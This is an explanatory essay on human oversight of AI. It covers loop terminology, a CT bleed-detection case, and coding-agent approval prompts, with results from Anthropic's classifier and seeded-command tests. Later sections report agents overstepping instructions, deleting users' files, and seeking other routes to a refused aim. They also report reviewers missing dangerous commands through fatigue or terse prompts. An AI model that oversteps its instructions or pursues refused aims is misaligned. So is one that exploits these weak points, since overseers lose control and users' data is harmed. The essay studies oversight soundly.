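# Human oversight of AI systems: in the loop, on the loop, in command, and the training each requires

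## What human oversight of an AI system is

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system in use and step in before it causes harm. People oversee systems that rank job applicants, advise air traffic controllers, dose insulin and read medical scans. A system tested before release still needs oversight because its accuracy drifts as the cases it handles change, equipment fails, attackers tamper with inputs, and some outputs turn out to be unfair to one group of people. European law requires oversight for high-risk systems, and many people elsewhere regard it as the last safeguard.

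The term "human oversight" has lacked an agreed meaning. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, trying to agree on one. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) records their discussions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops them into a framework. The framework defines oversight as what people do deliberately to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

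The word "deliberate" means that an organisation has to designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A clerk who happens to notice a mistake is therefore not an overseer, and Langer and colleagues likewise do not count patients who use a mental health chatbot as its overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight more widely, as any mechanism through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little direction and whose ordinary users have to approve their actions along the way. Under the wider definition, nearly all of these users are overseers, most of them presumably untrained. Under the narrower one, a company that gives its staff an agent and an "approve" button has not set up oversight until it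 has also assigned and prepared someone to do it. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about training. In that sense, an overseer is a person assigned and prepared to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks.

Judging oversight by the harm it prevents also means that a person's presence has no value by itself. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on automated decision-making, likewise states that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Adding a human can also make outcomes worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers sometimes introduce errors and biases of their own, and that a badly designed arrangement makes them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

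### The example: bleeding on a head CT scan

The framework includes a worked medical example. A patient arrives at the emergency department with a possible brain injury, and a CT scanner produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the head. An AI tool checks the images for bleeding inside the skull. If it finds any signs, it highlights the suspect region, attaches a probability score and can move the scan up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist reads the images, signs the report and alerts the stroke team or the neurosurgeons if necessary. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to treatment the patient does not need. The company that develops the tool is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

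In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three tools for detecting bleeding on 3,902 head scans from a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. Bleeding was present on 176 of the scans, or 4.5%. The best tool found 159 of these, missed 17, and wrongly flagged 39 scans that showed no bleeding. About one in five of its flags was therefore false, and only about one in 218 of the scans it left unflagged showed a bleed. The other two tools missed 68 and 64 bleeds and raised roughly a hundred false alarms each. Across the three tools, 99 of the 247 false marks were on normal anatomy in one area, the membrane between the two halves of the brain and the neighbouring blood channels.

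The radiologists erred too. The first to read each scan, usually a trainee on call, missed 24 bleeds and reported 21 that were not there. What makes the case interesting for oversight is that human and machine tended to miss different scans. The best tool caught 17 of the first reader's 24 misses, and the first reader caught 10 of the tool's 17. (All these miss counts are probably a little low. The researchers re-examined only scans that a radiologist or a tool had marked as positive or doubtful, so a bleed that everyone overlooked counts as a healthy scan.)

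Gaube and colleagues distinguish the task, which is diagnosing the patient, from the oversight of that task, and note that one person may hold both roles. The reporting radiologist, for example, does the task by reading the scan and oversees the tool by checking its flag against the images, case by case and in real time. Senior radiologists and clinical safety officers oversee the tool by looking each week or month for patterns that no single case would reveal, such as a rise in missed bleeds among one group of patients. Compliance officers and regulators check whether the hospital and the provider keep to medical device rules and contracts, and can restrict the tool or withdraw its approval.

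### From monitoring to intervention

All of these people follow the same cycle, which Gaube and colleagues model as a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk of what they find, decides whether to act, and intervenes if needed. The intervention changes the situation, and the overseer returns to monitoring.

Suppose the tool marks a bright spot near the edge of the brain. The radiologist monitors the tool by comparing the mark with the image, the patient's earlier scans and the emergency doctor's notes, and suspects a calcium deposit. Assessing the risk means asking how likely a bleed still is, and what would happen if doctors treated one that does not exist or ignored one that does. The radiologist may then decide to accept the flag, override it, look again, ask a colleague or do nothing, which is also a decision. The intervention, if there is one, is a changed report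 or an urgent phone call.

A safety officer's cycle of oversight runs over weeks. The officer might notice a cluster of overrides after a software update and consider whether the tool's performance has drifted. A governance committee could then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead could suspend it for the affected diagnoses and report the fault to the provider. A radiologist can override a flag but cannot retrain the model. The slower cycle depends on the radiologists' faster one, because the safety officer has much less evidence if radiologists correct errors without recording them.

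The cycle can fail at any point, and the framework lists conditions for both monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, the relevant information has to be available to the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the hospital, a scan may never reach the tool's server, so the absence of a flag is uninformative. A tired radiologist may fail to notice that a highlighted region lies on an image artefact. Another may notice it but rely too much on a confidence score that the provider has calibrated badly. For intervention, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. A night-shift trainee who suspects that the tool is failing may have no authority to switch it off, and a department with a long backlog may be reluctant to lose it. Langer and colleagues give a shorter list of the personal conditions for effective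 oversight: power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Oversight can also succeed to different degrees. At the least demanding level, which Gaube and colleagues call handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the overseer has to recognise bad output from a system that appears to be working. The most demanding level is synergy, where the human and the AI together outperform either alone. The Stockholm data give an idea of how much synergy could help. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that missed bleeds would have fallen from 24 to 7, with no additional false alarms, if the first radiologist had kept every finding of their own, accepted every correct flag from the best tool and dismissed every false one. This is best read as an upper limit for this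 tool and these readers, because it assumes flawless judgment of each flag. The tools were not in use at the hospital, and the radiologists never saw a flag.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Oversight can attach to each output, to the running system, or to the decision to use the system at all. The usual names for these modes in Europe come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the European Commission, whose work appeared in April 2019 as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A footnote in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of the same date, gives the definitions:

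- **Human in the loop** is "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The footnote adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- **Human on the loop** is the capability for human intervention "during the design cycle of the system", together with monitoring of its operation.
- **Human in command** is the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. That can include deciding not to use it.

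Later usage has narrowed the first two terms. In a Dagstuhl talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described "in the loop" as a human approving the AI's output and "on the loop" as a human monitoring the system and able to intervene, with no mention of the design cycle. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. In this narrower sense, a person in the loop must act before any output takes effect, while a person on the loop can change or stop what the system does by default.

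One hospital can use all three modes for the same tool. If the tool drafts a report and the draft has no effect until a radiologist signs it, the radiologist is in the loop. If the tool reorders the waiting list by itself while a radiologist watches and can undo the changes, the radiologist is on the loop. The managers and senior clinicians who chose the tool, set the limits on its use and can withdraw it are in command.

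The expert group did not rank the modes or treat oversight as sufficient protection. According to the European Commission paper, a system that humans can oversee less needs more testing and stricter governance, other things being equal. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea to the Commission's White Paper of 2020, which replaced the slogans with concrete measures. A human might validate an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards with the power to reverse it, or monitor the system and disable it in real time. Designers might also build in limits at which the system hands the decision to a person.

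The terms are older than these documents and originally had different meanings. In what engineers called supervisory control, a machine handles the moment-to-moment running of a vehicle or a plant while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when necessary. Gaube and colleagues cite 1978 work in this tradition by Sheridan and Verplank for the pairing of monitoring with intervention. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and Baum and Laux point out that the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" there bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback or labels from which a model learns.

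The machine learning sense of "human in the loop" causes the most confusion because it need not involve control over any decision. Baum and Laux give the examples of a worker who labels training data and a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Computer scientists use the term for both, though the worker cannot stop a bad decision. A buyer therefore learns very little from a provider's statement that its product keeps a human in the loop until the provider explains what the human can do, and when.

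### Names for errors and misplaced trust

Research on oversight uses a small set of terms for what goes wrong between a person and an automated system. Many of these ideas predate AI. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that automation bias first appeared in aviation research and only later in studies of clinical software.

| Term | Meaning | In the CT example |
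|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on automated advice that is wrong | The tool marks a calcium deposit and the radiologist reports a bleed. |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | The tool passes over a thin bleed and the radiologist, seeing no flag, overlooks it too. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it | Last year's scan shows the same bright spot, but the radiologist sides with the flag. |
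| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants | After a month without a known miss, the radiologist only skims unflagged scans. |
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong | The radiologist accepts one of the tool's 39 false flags. |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI output that is right | After several false flags in a shift, the radiologist dismisses a correct one. |
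| Appropriate reliance | Accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output | The radiologist keeps the 159 correct flags, rejects the 39 false ones and finds the 17 unflagged bleeds. |

Automation bias and complacency are explanations for commission and omission errors, which an auditor can in principle count. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2019 statement by European and North American radiology societies, attributes both kinds of error to automation bias and says that radiologists who read scans at high speed are especially prone to omissions. Complacency needs a separate term because it concerns how much a person checks, and a complacent radiologist can go for months without an error if the tool makes none.

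Over-reliance and under-reliance have to be measured together. A radiologist who ignored the best Stockholm tool would never accept a false flag, but would also miss the 17 bleeds that the tool found and the first reader did not. Training that only makes people more suspicious of a tool could have a similar effect.

It is also hard to tell when automation has caused an error. In Stockholm, the first reader and the best tool both missed the same 7 bleeds, but the radiologists were working without the tool. Had the department been using it, an auditor would probably have classed these misses as omission errors, assuming that the absence of a flag had lulled the radiologist. To show that a tool causes misses, a study has to compare people who have it with people who do not, on the same scans.

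## How in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command oversight differ

Baum and Laux distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop oversight causally, by asking whether the output would still take effect if the person did nothing. The words "in" and "on" suggest a difference in the person's distance from the machine, which Baum and Laux think is the wrong thing to look at.

These definitions apply to any process that produces an output, whether a prediction, a recommendation or an action. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs without outside intervention, but the person can prevent, change or override them, or change the process itself. In-the-loop oversight is like a closed gate, where traffic waits until someone opens it, while on-the-loop oversight is like a railway switch, which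 trains run over whether or not anyone moves it.

A person is in the loop only if the output needs their endorsement. If the hospital's software asks a radiologist for an opinion but sends the report anyway when none arrives, the radiologist is at most on the loop. If the report cannot leave without the radiologist's signature, the radiologist is in the loop, even if signing takes one second. Someone who watches, sees nothing wrong and does nothing is in the loop if the output needed their endorsement and on the loop if it did not. In the second case, their watching made no difference to the output, but Baum and Laux still do not regard it as idle, because the person would have stopped a faulty one.

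The test applies to the process as a whole. When a radiologist on the loop overrides a flag, that result depends on them as it would if they were in the loop, so the two roles can feel alike to the person doing them. The roles differ in all the other cases, because a process needs a person in the loop for every output but needs a person on the loop only for the outputs they change.

Taken literally, the definitions leave some gaps. If any of three radiologists on duty can sign a report, no single one is necessary, so "the person" has to mean whoever fills the role. If a tool sends out some reports by itself and holds others for a signature, neither definition fits the whole process, so it should be treated as two processes. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws such boundaries.

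### Levels of automation

Engineers have more often sorted these arrangements by degree of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels and first appeared in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scale and applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The same machine can therefore rate high for one function and low for another. For example, a CT tool that finds bleeds unaided but leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist rates high for analysis and very low for choosing an action.

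The table shows the revised scale with the causal test applied to it.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Gives no help (1), offers all the options (2), narrows them to a few (3) or suggests one (4) | In the loop: the person decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
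| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when the computer's own rules call for it (9) | On the loop, if the person can still stop or change something |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Neither |

Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as just another increment, although it changes the kind of role the person has. Suppose the radiologist is called away to a trauma case just as a report is ready. At level 5 the radiologist is in the loop, so inattention only delays the report. At level 6 the radiologist is on the loop, and the report goes out unread unless it is vetoed within ten minutes.

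The scale still captures differences that the causal test leaves out, and Baum and Laux present their taxonomy as a complement to it. At levels 7 to 9 the machine always acts first, but at level 9 a person may never learn of the action and so cannot correct it. Neither scheme distinguishes a two-second veto window from a ten-minute one, though that difference may matter more in practice than either classification.

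### When a person on the loop can step in

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement by timing. In synchronous involvement, a person watches the system as it runs and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, a person reviews daily logs or weekly audits after the individual decisions have taken effect, so they can only improve later ones, for example by adjusting a setting or having the provider retrain the model. In anticipatory involvement, a person sets limits and permissions before the system runs and does not watch it run.

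The length of a delay does not determine whether oversight happens "during" or "after" operation. If decisions wait in a batch for a day before they take effect, a reviewer can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux count this as oversight during operation with a delay. Their example is a batch released only after review, which seems to me to fail their own test.

A reviewer is on the loop only if the batch goes out at six o'clock whether or not they have finished, because a reviewer the batch has to wait for is in the loop.

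After-the-fact review is common. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for overseers, uses the taxonomy and classifies its own setting as after-the-fact review because people there review the system periodically.

Every design choice limits what a system will later do, so Baum and Laux add three conditions for a limit set in advance to count as oversight. The limit must apply to a live process, at some point between the provider's first release of the system and its final withdrawal. It must concern a particular setting, such as one hospital. The person who sets it must also be able to inspect the results and revise it; otherwise, the limit is part of the system's design. They expect oversight in advance to matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to judge each action.

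Overseeing in advance is close to being in command, and one committee may do both. A clinical lead who sets the score above which the CT tool flags a scan, and excludes patients who have just had brain surgery, is overseeing in advance. The lead is in command only if they also have the authority to decide whether the hospital uses the tool at all. Being in command also covers effects that no setting controls, such as what happens to trainees who no longer read scans unaided. Baum and Laux have no separate category for being in command. Their taxonomy covers systems in operation, so it excludes a decision not to buy the tool. Withdrawing a running tool would count as an on-the-loop intervention in the process itself.

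### Four versions of the CT tool, a car and a missile

The quickest way to classify an arrangement is to ask what happens if nobody acts.

| Version of the CT tool | If nobody acts | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The tool drafts a report that a radiologist must sign. | The report stays in the department. | In the loop |
| The tool moves suspected bleeds up the queue. A radiologist watches and can move them back. | The new order stands. | On the loop, during operation |
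| The tool sends out normal reports for unflagged scans. A radiologist later re-reads a sample. | The reports go out. | On the loop, after the fact |
| The tool sends out normal reports, but only for the patients and scores that a clinical lead has specified and regularly revises. | The reports go out within those limits. | On the loop, in advance |

The third version would be risky even with the best tool in the Stockholm study. That tool missed 17 bleeds, and those scans would all have been reported as normal. A radiologist who later re-read one in twenty of the 3,704 unflagged scans would on average have found about one of the missed bleeds. A review of that size would protect very few patients, and would detect a rise in the miss rate only if it were large.

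The mode of oversight depends on the output. In the second version, the radiologist is on the loop for the order of the queue but still reads each scan and signs each report, and so is in the loop for the diagnosis.

Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car. The driver must confirm each lane change, and so is in the loop for that task. The car chooses a route around traffic by itself, but the driver can overrule it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver does not meaningfully oversee the braking in real time. But a driver who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes, perhaps within a range fixed by law, oversees them in advance.

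Whether a human appears to control a weapon can depend on where the loop's boundary is drawn. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence projects, uses the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates an intercept course. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but nobody is in the loop for the guidance, so saying that the missile has or lacks a human in the loop means little unless the speaker specifies which loop.

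### Conflicting definitions

The same label can mean different things in different documents, and "in command" varies most. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire organisations can use to check their own systems, treats being in command as having authority over the system's overall activity. This includes deciding how much discretion people keep while using the system and making sure they can override it.

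*Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023) gives "in command" nearly the opposite meaning. It equates the term with the lowest degree of automation, in which a person takes an active part in every decision, as when someone uses a calculator. Such involvement means a very high workload, whereas the head of a hospital may be in command of a CT tool without ever looking at a scan. The white paper also describes the person in command as supervising the system's operation and deployment, so it contains both meanings. Kopeinik and colleagues criticize the field for using its terms vaguely and inconsistently.

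*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines the person in command as having ultimate authority over the system, but its example of this role is similar to its example of a person in the loop. The person in command is a researcher who reviews an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, then approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. The person in the loop is a researcher who confirms the system's choice of trial participants. If the recommendations in the first example have no effect until the researcher acts on them, then in both examples a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect.

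The meaning of "on the loop" also varies. In guidance for companies, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), defines it as intervention after an automated action, with the possibility of reversing it. In the loop, a person validates each action beforehand. The veto window of level 6 fits neither definition, because the person can stop the action before it happens but does not have to approve it. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA repeats the expert group's broader wording, which includes monitoring the system while it operates.

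Here, "in command" has the expert group's meaning of authority over the system as a whole. If it meant taking part in every decision, it would largely duplicate "in the loop" and leave no name for the people who can take the tool out of service. "On the loop" covers all three timings, including a veto before the output takes effect.

In this usage, being in command means having authority over the arrangement. This is separate from whether people are in or on the loop, which the causal test decides by how an output comes about. A hospital needs someone in command whether its radiologists approve each report or only watch the queue. AESIA takes the same view and asks organisations to provide for human command whichever of the other two modes they choose.

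### Whether approval counts as oversight

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, properly speaking, is always on the loop. They define an overseer as someone prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and argue that such a person supervises the process from outside. Someone who has to click "approve" before anything can happen is part of the process, and may click without judging anything. Baum and Laux see a similar contrast in European law, between a rule about whether a human took part in a decision and a rule about whether oversight is effective.

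Requiring a person to make the final decision does not by itself provide oversight. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool's recommendation, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). When people rely this heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were acting autonomously and to add effective oversight.

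The expert group uses the terms differently. Its questionnaire lists "is overseen by a Human-in-the-Loop" as one of several options that an organisation can tick together. AESIA goes further and usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, as when a doctor has to confirm or adjust every dose that an insulin system proposes. AESIA also advises against relying on people on the loop in high-risk cases, which would amount to advice against oversight if it were read using the other vocabulary, in which all oversight is on the loop.

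The argument from rubber-stamping is inconclusive because it applies equally to on-the-loop oversight, where a guard who never looks at the monitors oversees nothing. Routine approval shows that requiring a person's sign-off is not enough for oversight. The expert group does not deny this, since it asks in the next item of its questionnaire whether the people in all three modes have had specific training. The claim also does not follow from the definition of an overseer alone. A trained radiologist who compares every draft report with the images, and refuses to sign the bad ones, is prepared, monitors consciously and intervenes. Baum and Laux would reply that this radiologist has two roles, signatory and overseer. That description is coherent, but it means accepting that one person can exercise oversight while approving outputs.

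It is more practical to count approval as oversight if the approver is prepared for the task, has the relevant information and can refuse. A required signature guarantees only that someone had the chance to stop an output, so the important measure in either mode is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the overseer stops.

### When one person runs and oversees a process

The distinction between the two roles is still useful because it explains a conflict within many jobs. A reporting radiologist has to produce reports for the department to function. As an overseer of the tool, they should also slow down when a flag looks odd, and perhaps argue for suspending the tool even as the waiting list grows. Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias in this position. Taking part in the work makes a person familiar with it and keeps them engaged, but they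 can lose the distance they need to judge it.

The person's judgment may also become more dependent on the tool. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension of their taxonomy and ask whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. An operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and decides from their own knowledge of logistics could have done so, which Baum and Laux call complementary intelligence. A doctor in intensive care who has long worked with an early-warning system may have learned to see danger in the patterns that the system picks out. This is hybrid intelligence, and it persists even when the doctor overrides an alert. Both people are on the loop, but the doctor is less likely to notice a kind of danger that the system has always missed.

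A separate overseer is not always feasible, because the person running the process may be the only one with the skill and access to check it. Baum and Laux suggest two responses. One is to add independent people at other levels, who review patterns across many cases or check compliance with the rules. The other is to design the system so that it exposes disagreement between the operator's judgment and an independent benchmark. In the hospital, a second radiologist could read some of the scans without seeing the tool's flags or the first report, and the department could then discuss the differences. This would catch some errors that the first radiologist and the tool had both made, but usually after the report had gone out. Baum and Laux offer these responses as design principles, without experiments testing how well they work, and acknowledge that neither removes the conflict.

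## Approving each output before it takes effect

Many software developers who use AI coding agents are in the loop, like the radiologist who signs or rejects the CT tool's draft reports. These agents write code and carry out actions on the developer's computer, and they often have to stop until the developer permits the next action. Much of the recent evidence about approval comes from coding agents, because developers answer these requests many times a day and the companies that make the agents can count the answers.

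### From request to decision

The system prepares an output and holds it for review. In the hospital, the output is a draft report. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, it is usually a file edit or a command to run on the computer. The software then displays a request for approval, and the reviewer checks the output as much as they want before approving or refusing it.

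Reviewers see different amounts of information. The radiologist has the full set of images next to the draft. A developer approving a file change may see a "diff", which shows the lines the agent wants to add and remove. For commands, developers usually see much less. Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and a few products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems agents had caused with users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

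Some approved outputs have permanent effects, such as deleting files that have no backup. An approval may also cover later actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, notes that some coding agents let the user approve a single action or grant broader permission for the session or longer. A developer who grants the broader permission is no longer in the loop for the later actions it covers.

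Refusing an output stops it, but the system may then try to achieve the same thing another way. When a radiologist rejects a draft, they write a different report and the decision is final. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a coding agent is designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. A developer who objected to the agent's aim, and not just to that particular command, has to recognise the same aim in the next request.

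### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough subject knowledge to recognise a wrong output, which may look much like a right one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Some of the knowledge a reviewer needs is about the setting in which the output will take effect. A command that deletes a database is harmless if the database is a test copy and disastrous if customers are using it, and the command may look the same in both cases.

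A reviewer's knowledge is of limited use without evidence other than the system's own account, yet human reviewers usually see the system's explanation and may see little else. If the CT tool drafts a report of "no bleeding" with 98% confidence, the score comes from the same analysis as the draft, so the reviewer needs the images, last year's scan and the emergency doctor's notes to tell whether that analysis went wrong. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic applied the same principle to a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each of Claude Code's actions. The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user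 wanted.

Checking independent evidence generally takes longer than reading the output. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

The reviewer also needs authority to refuse, which in practice means being allowed to delay the work. A radiologist may be allowed to reject a draft, but if the department has scheduled two minutes per scan, each rejection makes the next patient wait. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

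### How many errors get through

The number of errors that pass a reviewer depends on the number of outputs N, the base rate of errors p (the share of outputs that are wrong) and the catch rate h (the share of wrong outputs the reviewer stops). The system produces N·p wrong outputs, of which N·p·(1−h) take effect. If each output takes t seconds to review, the total review time is N·t seconds.

The Stockholm data give a realistic N and p. Counting both missed bleeds and false flags, the best tool was wrong on 56 of 3,902 scans, so p was about 1.4%. Suppose a hospital turned each of the tool's verdicts into a draft report, and a radiologist spent three minutes on each draft and stopped 80% of the wrong ones. The review would take 195 hours and let about 11 wrong reports through. If the hospital cut the time to one minute per draft and the catch rate fell to 50%, the review would take 65 hours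 and 28 wrong reports would go out. (The times and catch rates here are invented. A hospital would have to measure its own.)

The radiologist spends most of this time on drafts that are already correct. At three minutes per draft, stopping one wrong draft takes more than four hours of review. A tool with half as many errors would double that time, so as a system improves, each error takes longer to catch and careful review of every output becomes harder to justify.

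The formula omits the errors that reviewers introduce. If the radiologist wrongly changed just 0.5% of the 3,846 correct drafts, that would create 19 new errors, more than the 11 that slipped through. The review would still be worthwhile, since it would have removed 45. But if the radiologist wrongly changed more than about 1.2% of the correct drafts, the hospital would send out more wrong reports than if nobody had reviewed them. When errors are rare, a reviewer has to be very reliable on the correct outputs to do any good at all. (This counts all errors equally, and a missed bleed may be much worse than a false alarm.)

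It also treats the catch rate h as fixed, but h may fall as the number of requests N grows because of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many similar requests. If h does fall, doubling N will more than double the number of errors that pass.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reported a test of how often people stop a dangerous command. It also announced that, for most individual and team subscribers, a classifier would decide whether to allow actions that previously required the user's approval.

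Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The command was a seeded error, meaning a known error placed in someone's work without real consequences.

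The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second check is most valuable when it catches cases that the first one misses, and in Anthropic's test the human testers rarely did. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers would have added so little because they caught few commands overall and did even worse on those the classifier missed, stopping 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The Stockholm radiologists complemented their tool much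 better. The first reader found 10 of the 17 bleeds that the best tool missed.

The testers' catch rate also depended on when the command appeared. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

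Each tester saw only one seeded command, so a catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. An employer would select careful reviewers in the first case and change the working conditions in the second. Finding out which is true would require testing each person with several seeded errors.

It is hard to know how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a real codebase. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

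Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this test, but not how many harmless ones they refused. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100% on that measure. In its engineering post, Anthropic had reported both kinds of error for an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second sample is small, but the miss rate is not far from the 11% in the later test, so the classifier's result looks credible. Even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have been well behind the classifier.

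### A test in which people caught more

People had a much higher catch rate in an independent experiment with easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. In one version of the experiment, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

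The catch rate varied widely with the action. Only 7 of the 34 participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many probably saw the call as helpful, so some of the missed errors Yan counts reflect disagreement about what an assistant may do unasked. The commands in Anthropic's test, by contrast, were plainly dangerous.

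That makes the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% more striking, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, made only 18 decisions, and had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. More than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. The comparison does show that people can stop most bad actions at 8 seconds each, at least in a short session where bad actions are common and easy to understand. People approving a coding agent's actions usually don't have those advantages.

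### What a 97% approval rate means

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic, which reported 93% in an earlier engineering post. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate alone cannot show poor review, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose 3 requests in every 100 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 3 and approves 97%, but a reviewer who refuses 3 at random has the same approval rate and stops, on average, only 3% of the dangerous requests. If only 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves 97% must be refusing some harmless ones. To tell good review from bad, an organisation needs the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse.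 Measuring it requires either planting errors or finding out afterwards which approved actions were wrong.

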